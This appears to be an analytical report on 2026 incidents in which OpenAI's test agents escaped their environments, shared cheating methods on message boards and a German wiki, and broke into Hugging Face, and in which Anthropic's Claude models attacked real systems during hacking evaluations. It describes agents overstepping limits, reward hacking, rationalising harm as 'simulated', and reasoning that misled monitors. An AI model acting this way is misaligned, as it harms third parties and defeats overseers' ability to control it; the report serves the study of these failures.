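| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | The security tool raised another alert | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
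| July 20 | Stolen passwords and keys that OpenAI found matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI did not know for about a week (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 20, OpenAI published a blog post about models that tried to leave their test environments during long runs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentioned the post the next day in its coverage of the company's public admission about the break-in.

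The decision on June 27 to let the test continue looks the worst in hindsight, because staff had correctly identified the source of the alert and knew that the agents were using a message board two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI has not published its reasons. One possible reason is that an alarm about hacking is easy to explain away during a hacking test. It would also help to know how many similar alerts staff had handled that month and how many had turned out to be harmless, but those figures are missing, as are comparable ones for Challenger.

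Stopping the test on June 27 might not have prevented the break-in, because the attack grew out of new test runs that began on July 8, after the July 7 restart. By then, the research model had also spent weeks in training runs that sometimes rewarded it for cheating. A pause would have helped only if OpenAI had also required someone to explain the agents' behavior before the tests resumed. Restarting the tests was therefore probably the more important decision.

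### The restart on July 7

The staff who responded on July 5 treated the problem as a security fault. They found the weakness that had given the agents administrator rights, closed it, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the service. They also told the company that makes the software. The rebuild erased the message board, though that was not its purpose.

The repair would have been a reasonable response to an ordinary software flaw, but it removed only one opportunity. The agents still had impossible tasks and strong reasons to look for help, and by July 8 they had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

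OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand the importance of the agents' communication. One team had already seen the board in May, and the staff who handled the June alert also knew about it. If the leaders had known, they would have seen that the agents had been sharing discoveries for weeks and might well find another way out. This is a good example of structural secrecy, like the unanswered memos at Babcock & Wilcox.

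OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter summary it wrote "should have", conceding that somebody had enough information to act.

Both documents are the company's account of itself. Leaders are also more comfortable with an explanation in which they lacked information than with one in which they had it and carried on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The Rogers Commission could read memos by Thiokol's engineers and question the engineers under oath, but no comparable evidence is public for the on-call staff of June 27 or for whoever approved the restart.

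The outside investigation did not fill this gap. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on what the agents did from July 7 to 13. Their work did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. They took no payment, and they say their report notes any redaction by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions. Their findings about the agents are valuable, but they did not check OpenAI's account of who knew what.

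*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several critics of this arrangement. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argued that groups like METR depend on AI companies for access and have to stay on good terms with them. Representative Greg Casar told OpenAI he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent, and it was more than OpenAI had to do. Still, an accident inquiry that leaves out the organization's decisions will find mostly technical causes.

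### Monitors used elsewhere

OpenAI already had a tool, chain-of-thought monitoring, that might have caught the agents. An automated system reads the reasoning that a model writes down as it works and flags signs of improper behavior. The company was using such monitors on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests.

OpenAI could have measured the model's full ability by turning off the filter and keeping the monitor. A filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking, but a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm does not change what the model can do. OpenAI's only explanation for leaving out the monitor is that it had focused its monitoring on coding work inside the company rather than on research. Cost may have contributed, because such monitoring takes a lot of computing, but no public document gives that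 as the reason.

According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company had improved its monitors by studying this incident, and a monitor built in June would not have had those improvements.

A new alarm would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. Staff let the test continue after the real alert on June 27, which came two weeks before the break-in and much earlier than the new alarm would have. Chain-of-thought monitoring would have given them better evidence, including agents' written statements that they were probably doing something unauthorized. But OpenAI had no rule requiring anyone to stop a run on such evidence.

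### Warnings that reached executives

Other warnings did reach executives. In emails seen by The New York Times, two employees told them months before the incident that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), The Straits Times' reprint of the New York Times article. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and deals promptly with problems people report.

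These emails are the best evidence about the missing monitors, because they predate the incident and describe the gap that later mattered. They also complicate the structural secrecy explanation. The leaders handling the July 5 incident may not have known about the message board, a problem that calls for better reporting. But executives had heard that monitoring during tests was inadequate, so leaving it that way was a choice about priorities.

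Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy center at Georgetown University, also blamed speed. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI companies are "not taking the time to do things well". Toner resigned from OpenAI's board in 2023 after supporting an attempt to remove Sam Altman, so she isn't a neutral observer, but the emails support her claim. Schedule pressure is the best-documented explanation for the lack of monitoring. There is no comparable evidence about the decisions of June 27 and July 7, although a restart within two days would fit a company in a hurry.

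More than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI was using increasingly aggressive training methods to compete with Anthropic on hacking skills, according to OODA Loop's summary, *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*. Some said the company had been warned, after tests in which models escaped their environments and attempted real damage, that these methods could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. Staff in testing and security were "freaked out" but not surprised.

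OpenAI's later analysis partly supports the people who described their warnings after the break-in, though they may remember those warnings as clearer than they were. The company found that during one training run the research model had increasingly learned to probe its surroundings, particularly when the tools it needed were missing or broken. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to copy it and was rewarded for a correct answer. OpenAI discovered this pattern when it reviewed old records, so the analysis confirms that the danger was real but not that managers had understood it.

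OpenAI's general approach may also have encouraged staff to repair the fault and carry on. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the company's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the fall of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Trial and error can be a sensible way to find faults that nobody could predict if the errors are small and the company notices them, but in July Hugging Face suffered the consequences and noticed before OpenAI did.

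Strategic ignorance is the explanation with the least support, because nobody has produced evidence that managers left the monitors off for fear of what they would find. A lack of valid measures is also an unconvincing explanation, since OpenAI had working monitors and built its new test of break-ins within about five weeks.

### The German wiki

A second incident came to light in September. For roughly two months, OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers, as another message board, where they shared ways to cheat on the tasks OpenAI had given them. Nolan reports more than 15,000 edits by agents, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, reports about 18,000 posts.

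Two outsiders discovered the activity in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorized AI agents. They were Sydney Von Arx, who runs a nonprofit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader. At first, the evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was circumstantial. About half the accounts had names that suggested a connection to it, and much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI and many others use. OpenAI confirmed its role after Reuters published the story on September 4.

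According to Reuters, unnamed employees said they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but the accusation Nolan describes was about executives, so the denial does not settle it. The company declined to say when it had learned of the incident. It described the wiki as similar to misbehavior it had already disclosed, said the industry had no standard for reporting such events, and promised to publish one within weeks.

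The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* places the incident in May. Nightingale found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site, which suggests that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If they did so before July 7, somebody at OpenAI knew that agents had built a message board outside the company's network while colleagues were restarting the tests. A later shutdown would be relevant only to what OpenAI told the public afterward, not to the restart.

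OpenAI's security tool raised alerts on June 27 and July 19, so The Next Web goes too far when it also claims that automated detection had not found a single breakout at OpenAI or Anthropic. The wiki better illustrates the limits of internal monitoring, because outsiders with no access to OpenAI's records identified the activity.

OpenAI's argument about missing standards has some merit. No US law required it to report the wiki. In the European Union, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days in the worst cases. But Constantin points out that the deadlines in the EU's code of practice apply to security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki of agents' notes fits neither category well. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report from OpenAI but did not confirm when. Even without a legal duty to report, the company could have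 answered questions from Congress. Representative Pat Ryan says he and Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask about similar cases, and that it refused to answer.

### Did employees keep quiet?

Research on organizational silence offers one explanation of why warnings disappear. In 2000, the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that employees often withhold what they know about problems because they believe speaking up is pointless or dangerous. Morrison and Milliken traced this belief to managers who fear negative feedback and assume they know best, and to organizations with few channels for criticism. In a later study with Patricia Hewlin, they interviewed 40 employees about concerns the employees had kept from their bosses. The most common reason was fear of being labeled negatively and damaging relationships they valued.

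Fear of speaking up explains little of what happened at OpenAI before July. Two employees wrote to executives, others reportedly warned about the training methods, and the staff on call investigated the June alert and gave their advice. Little is known about the team that saw the message board in May. Its members may have kept quiet, reported it to someone who did nothing, or thought it was just a curiosity. Only the first would be silence in Morrison and Milliken's sense.

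Their theory may fit the aftermath better. People who raise a concern and hear that the tests must move quickly could reasonably decide not to raise the next one. Employees who knew about the wiki reportedly felt pressure not to discuss it. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. No public evidence connects the dismissals with the wiki, but they may still have made colleagues more careful about what they said and to whom.

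The available evidence probably understates how often employees kept quiet about what they noticed. Journalists hear from employees who are willing to talk, and a decision not to email an executive leaves no record. A more informative source would be an anonymous survey asking the staff who worked on these tests what they had noticed and whether they had reported it.

### Had OpenAI grown used to the danger?

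Seven months before the break-in, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance to AI companies. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his essay at length. Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let AI models take consequential actions although the models do not reliably follow instructions. Usually nothing goes wrong, and companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. They then relax their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time".

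Rehberger was mainly concerned with outsiders who trick a model by hiding instructions in the text it reads. At OpenAI, nobody outside the company tricked the agents. OpenAI had built and tested an isolated environment for its models, and it trusted that environment rather than simply trusting the models.

His argument fits the June 27 decision fairly well. OpenAI's standard called for isolating these agents from one another. Staff noticed a clear departure from that standard, investigated it and judged that the test could continue. Vaughan found the same sequence in the shuttle program's response to damaged O-rings. OpenAI also described cheating by models as a common and long-standing problem and said it had patched most cases, which resembles the way NASA came to regard foam loss as a maintenance issue.

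The response on July 5 fits Rehberger's claim less well. When staff discovered that someone had gained administrator rights, they took the service offline the same day and repaired it. They classified the event too narrowly, but they did not accept it as normal. Normalization also takes time. Vaughan could follow years of flight reviews with written reasons for each decision to continue, whereas the public record on OpenAI covers two months and includes only one such decision, without the reasons. Rehberger's claim is plausible but unproven in this case. Internal records of earlier alerts could settle it, especially if they showed staff approving behavior in June that they would have stopped in January.

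### The rules OpenAI added

OpenAI announced many changes on August 26. Some were already in place, while others were plans.

| Measure | What it does | Status on August 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New evaluation | Measures how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym | In use, but with no published limit |
| Required monitoring | Covers reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools; for Astra-class models, covers all other use of tools too | Required, with coverage still expanding |
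| 30-minute rule | Tells staff to pause a run after a severe alert unless they can show that it is a false alarm | In force |
| Severity thresholds in training | Determine whether to contain a problem at once, correct it during the run or fix it before the next one | Announced, with no published values |
| Escalation rules | Define which behavior staff must report, and who can stop or restart a run | In development |
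| Company-wide shutdown tool | Finds and stops every test of a given type | In development |

In the new evaluation, models were more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. But in a very large test, even a rare failure is likely to happen at least once. Suppose 2% of agents attempt a break-in without those protections and one in 5,000 attempts it with them. If OpenAI launches 20,000 protected agents and they act independently, the chance that at least one attempts a break-in is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%.

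The rate would have to be about one in two million per agent to bring that chance to 1%. By the same arithmetic as for the kettles, OpenAI would need about six million runs without an attempt to be 95% confident of that rate. The assumption that agents act independently is also too optimistic, because in July one agent set up the main message board and about 1,200 used it. An evaluation can show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one, but it can't replace a quick way to stop a test.

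The 30-minute rule addresses that need by putting the burden of proof on those who want to continue, unlike on the night before Challenger's launch. On June 27, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to pause. This makes sense if pauses are much cheaper than break-ins. For example, if a pause costs $50,000 and a break-in costs $50 million, pausing is worthwhile when it has more than a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a break-in.

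The rule might not have stopped the test in June. Staff had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have called it a false alarm. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, such as violations of a critical security boundary, and the June alert came from a conventional security tool, not a chain-of-thought monitor. OpenAI was still working out how to rate the severity of different warnings. Staff could also have concluded that the activity was real but harmless, a case the published wording does not clearly cover.

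The rule's effect also depends on how often alerts are false alarms. Staff who have to clear ten harmless alerts a week will learn to clear them quickly, and may do the same with a real one. OpenAI could guard against this by publishing how many severe alerts it received, how many led to a pause, and how many of those pauses turned out to be justified.

Permission to stop a run is of limited use if staff cannot find every part of the run. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on July 29 it found and shut down another version that was still running. The planned shutdown tool should solve this problem. OpenAI is also working on systems that would end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

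The conditions for restarting are just as important, given what happened on July 7. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped routinely approving restarts. It now decides separately for each kind of work and requires a restricted environment, monitoring and review. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested smaller runs for evidence that the models would behave as intended. This is closer to a release criterion than anything OpenAI applied in early July, though the company has not said how much evidence would be enough.

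### What was in force for Astra

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed its next major model, Astra, while it re-examined its safety practices. A different internal model from the same family had taken part in the July 19 intrusion into OpenAI's own network. Astra came out in September.

By then, the new evaluation existed, and the monitoring requirement and the 30-minute rule were in force, since OpenAI had described both as current practice in August. The August documents do not show whether OpenAI had finished the severity thresholds, the escalation rules or the shutdown tool before the launch. All of these measures concern how the company trains, tests and uses its models internally, and none sets a result that a model must achieve before public release.

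The most important of the new rules also became harder to apply with Astra. Monitors that read a model's reasoning work best when the model writes down what it intends to do. The agents in July did so very openly, which helps explain why OpenAI's monitors performed well when it ran them on the old records. According to Nolan, OpenAI's evaluations found that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about potential misbehavior. A monitor could therefore run on every test, as the rule requires, and still miss an incident that it would have caught in July. However, the monitors also examine which tools the agents use and what they do with them.

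## Anthropic's search of its own test records in 2026

Anthropic also tests its models' hacking skills and keeps transcripts of the runs. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face. On July 23, Anthropic began searching its own transcripts for similar incidents, and by the next day it had found three. In each, a version of its AI model Claude had entered a real organization's systems during what was supposed to be a simulation.

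Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found unauthorized access in six of them, the earliest from April. Two of the three affected organizations had not noticed the access, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. All the evidence had been in its files for weeks or months.

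### What the transcripts contained

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must retrieve a piece of text hidden on another machine. Irregular, a security company that works for Anthropic, built the test environments. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

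In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. In all four, it continued after writing in its reasoning that the system was real.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it before the library removed it about an hour later, and the model used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated. In the third incident, a research model that Anthropic had not released broke into one company's application and stopped when it realized that its target was real.

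These runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the transcripts were long. Anyone who had read the right pages would have seen that something was wrong.

### The open connection

Anthropic attributes the internet access to a misunderstanding with Irregular. In its July report, it says neither company knew the connection was open, but does not explain what each had misunderstood. An Irregular spokesperson told Axios that the company was still investigating (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). Axios also corrected its story to clarify that Anthropic's models, unlike OpenAI's, had not escaped from a sealed environment.

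Because the work was divided between two companies, each could easily assume that the other had checked the connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the tests relied largely on a single defense, the setup of the environment. Nobody had verified the setup before each test, and no monitor was ready to stop a run if the setup failed.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than as independent failures of four models. The outlet had earlier linked breaches at three AI labs to one vendor. This link supports closer checks on contractors, but a contractor's mistake cannot be the whole explanation. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet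 during one of the institute's own tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Why nobody had looked

By April, Anthropic was monitoring its internal coding agents for misbehavior. A METR employee had also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of its monitoring and security systems, with results published in March. But for test runs, Anthropic generally had automated tools review only a sample of transcripts afterward, though it watched some high-risk tests more closely. The company admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

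A sample is a poor way to find something this rare. If Anthropic had picked 5% of the 141,006 transcripts at random, it would have had a 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, chance of including at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, it would have needed to review 39% of the transcripts. Anthropic has not published the size of its samples. Even a reviewer who read one of the six might have been looking for something else, such as whether the model had solved the exercise.

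Sampling makes sense for estimating how often a common problem occurs, but for a rare and serious event it is better to search every transcript for a few specific signs. The most likely explanation for Anthropic's delay in doing so is that people trusted the test environment and saw no reason to check whether a model had left it. The lack of a valid measure does not explain the delay, because the first search took about a day, which shows that Anthropic had the tools. There is also no public evidence that anyone avoided the search for fear of what it might find.

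Anthropic's first full search missed an incident. To publish quickly, the company had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in the overlooked runs, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had been unable to abort its task and had broken into outside systems. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same contractor.

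Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but the reviewer was a version of the model under investigation, and some of the incidents involved misleading reasoning by that model.

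### Was the risk already recognized?

Anthropic had described both kinds of misbehavior in earlier safety reports, which it calls system cards. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. For example, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. For example, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had searched for users' login details.

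METR had also collected such cases across the industry in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information for the report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had broken out of test environments, and others had faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

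| Source of the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies that asked not to be named | 2 |

Nearly half of the 44 incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* come from Anthropic's own publications. This probably has more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how its models compare with others. METR also picked the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. The incidents are therefore examples and cannot be used to calculate how often agents misbehave.

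METR's most useful conclusion for the companies was that routine monitoring could have caught every case, because none of the agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. From May on, all four companies therefore had a published reason to read their transcripts more systematically.

Anthropic had acted on related warnings inside its training program. In February it discarded three days of training for Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults. But Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms.

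Anthropic had recognized that its models might overreach, but no public document from before July shows that anyone there suspected an open internet connection in a contractor's test. This is an in-between case, like that of the engineer who wrote that "sensors can fail" without identifying the defect. The general warning should have been reason enough to check the connection, because hacking tests reward a model for persisting and finding ways around obstacles, and companies run them thousands of times.

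### What six runs in 141,006 means

Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,501, or about 0.004%. The models would easily meet a limit of, say, one in 10,000, but the figure depends heavily on what the company chooses to count.

| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Runs with unauthorized access in the first review | 6 in 141,006, or one in 23,501 |
| Separate incidents in the first review | 3 in 141,006, or one in 47,002 |
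| Runs with unauthorized access in the wider search | 7 in about 481 million, or one in 69 million |

The wider search found one more bad run, but its rate was almost 3,000 times lower because it added hundreds of millions of transcripts, many from work unrelated to hacking. A company could keep lowering its rate by adding harmless records. The seventh run can't simply be added to the first row, because it came from transcripts that the first review had left out.

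The first review has a similar problem. It covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the July report does not give the number in which the connection was open and the model had a reason to use it. The rate at which the models broke into real systems would be one in 1,000 if there were 6,000 such runs, and one in 100 if there were 600.

The estimated rate is also uncertain because there are so few cases. Four of the six runs were of the same exercise, so it is safer to count three independent incidents. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about one incident in 228,000 runs to one in 16,000.

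The rate also treats all six runs alike, although one model stopped on its own and another downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. Suppose model A breaks into a real system once in 23,501 runs and causes $1,000 of damage each time, while model B does so a tenth as often but causes $1 million of damage each time. B has the lower rate, but its expected damage per run is 100 times higher than A's.

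Finally, the expected number of break-ins depends on the number of runs. At a rate of one in 23,501 runs, a company that does 1,000 runs will probably see no break-ins, while one that does 10 million should expect about 425. This calculation would be wrong for the public versions of Claude, because they have safeguards that Anthropic had switched off for these tests and because most users don't ask for a cyberattack.

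The rate reflects the contractor's mistake as much as the models' behavior. If Irregular had closed the connection, the rate would have been zero with the same models. The count was a good reason to repair the tests, but nobody could use it to judge whether a particular model was fit for release. The NRC's precursor program avoids part of this problem by scoring each event as well as counting it.

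### From a count to a test

To compare models in the same situations, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents, including an exercise that a model could solve only by exceeding its permissions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of these simulations. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

The simulation's 80% rate is compatible with one in 23,501 in the original records, because every simulated run includes a temptation that was rare in those records. Unlike the count, the simulation is an evaluation. The newer models did better, but 30% is still a high rate for severe harm.

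One weakness of the simulation is that the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. A model that behaves badly in a simulation might be more careful in a real system, or it might excuse the same behavior there by claiming that the system is simulated, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult to know how worrying the results are. It has added tests of this kind to its pre-release checks, but its summary of the results gives no rate of harmful actions at which Anthropic would hold a model back.

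Anthropic's experiments also led it to change its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, partly because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, it judged 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, but during the run it had clearly acknowledged this in about 1% of its steps.

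In another experiment, researchers reminded the model to stay within the limits of its task. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three steps since the reminder. This suggests that a warning at the start of a 30-hour run offers little protection.

In July, Anthropic had highlighted that the research model, its newest, stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When researchers replayed parts of the run, the model usually continued the attack. It may have stopped the first time by luck, so the original outcome was weak evidence of safety, as a shuttle's safe return was.

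### Pauses and new rules

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. By August 31, it had resumed the tests and most of the training, but some high-risk training tasks were still on hold until someone could review them.

The company now uses a monitor that blocks an action before it happens if a model tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The monitor ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside testers who work with less restricted models to follow a set of rules:

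- Confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.
- Check that the exercise can be solved, because models often look for other routes when it can't.
- State which systems the model may attack, and phrase the limits as orders. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if the connection turns out to be open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the model goes beyond those limits.

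These rules govern how people run a test. Like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, they do not set a result that a model must achieve before release.

Monitoring may also be harder than METR's report suggested in May. When Anthropic tested its new tools on the old transcripts, the monitors that block actions reliably caught the behavior. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written argument that it was in a simulation led them to the same wrong conclusion. A search of old transcripts that relies on the model's explanations could therefore miss the cases in which those explanations are wrong.

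### METR's investigation

On July 28, METR called on AI companies to log incidents of this kind and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The researchers would need to find out how far the misbehavior went, whether it began in a particular part of training, and whether the proposed remedy would work. METR wants access to complete transcripts and training data, permission to interview staff, and the ability to run the models itself for this work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

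METR's agreement with Anthropic comes fairly close to that. METR has an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and can look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had far less time and did not examine OpenAI's decisions. The investigation of Anthropic could reveal more if METR also asks who decided to review only samples of the test transcripts, and why.

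### Evaluators inside the companies

In the fall, Anthropic also began giving outsiders access before anything had gone wrong. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

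Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the earlier terms. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage, though it removed nothing.

Under the new terms, METR saw far more but could publish less of what it saw. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

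The concern about competitors is reasonable, and greater access produces more material that a company wants to protect. But readers then have to trust METR's judgment instead of checking the evidence. METR's independence therefore matters more, and Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports doubts about the independence of such evaluators and the science behind their tests. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for their work.

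OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators, according to Huo. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new ones. But an exercise limited to one monitoring system would probably miss a problem like Anthropic's, which arose in a contractor's tests that nobody was monitoring closely.

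### Measuring from outside

Outsiders can also measure some risks without access to a company's records. For example, they could give every company's models the same tasks, count how often each model cheats and publish the rates.

Such rates would be easier to compare than Anthropic's six runs, because the models would face the same scenarios. They would also make it harder for a company to leave cheating unmeasured, since customers and journalists could look up the results. But a cheating rate has some of the same shortcomings as a rate of break-ins. It counts a faked test result the same as serious damage, and it cannot block a release unless someone with authority sets a limit.

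Outsiders can test only publicly available models unless the developer cooperates. The research model that broke into a company's application during Anthropic's tests was not meant for general release, so only Anthropic and people it gave access could have found the transcript of the break-in.

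## AI risks that were given thresholds before an incident

Anthropic searched its transcripts for break-ins only after OpenAI's agents had harmed another company. AI companies set thresholds for some other dangers before any incident. OpenAI published its first thresholds for biological, chemical and cyber risks in December 2023, well before any of its models came close to reaching them.

The earlier cases need to be compared with risks that were given thresholds before an incident. Most of the earlier cases drew attention because something had gone wrong, which makes it hard to tell which of an organization's habits mattered. For example, schedule pressure wouldn't explain accidents if nine out of ten organizations were short of time both among those that had an accident and among those that didn't. Someone who studied only the organizations that had accidents would probably mistake it for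 a cause. Social scientists call this error selecting on the dependent variable, because researchers choose cases by their outcome.

A lack of incidents can be as ambiguous for AI as it was for the diabetes drugs. If no terrorist uses a chatbot to make a weapon, the company's safeguards may not be the reason.

### From a harm scenario to a threshold

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, turns a danger into a release criterion in five steps. For the "High" threshold in two areas, they look like this:

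| Step | Biological weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm scenario | More frequent attacks with known germs by people outside governments | Automation multiplies the number of cyberattacks and overwhelms defenders |
| Capability | Meaningful help for someone with only basic training | Running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| Test | Questions about five stages of making and releasing a weapon | Exercises in which the model must turn software flaws into working attacks |
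| Threshold | A preset score suggests the model has the capability, and a group of OpenAI leaders makes the final finding | The same |
| Safeguards | Protection against theft of the model, and against misuse before release | The same, plus protection against the model acting on its own in large-scale internal use |

A higher threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

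OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools and settings available, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals. If the automated scores are high, the company can order slower and more expensive studies, such as experiments in a biology laboratory. It treats every result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since people often find better ways to use a model after its release. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had, much as uncertainty counts against a new drug under the QT limit.

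The biological threshold also has a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, not with the previous year's model, so that small increases from one model to the next don't add up unnoticed.

### Two precautionary decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). A model needs the next level if it reaches a capability threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet established that it is far enough below the threshold. Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under ASL-2. It trained them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and used basic security to protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

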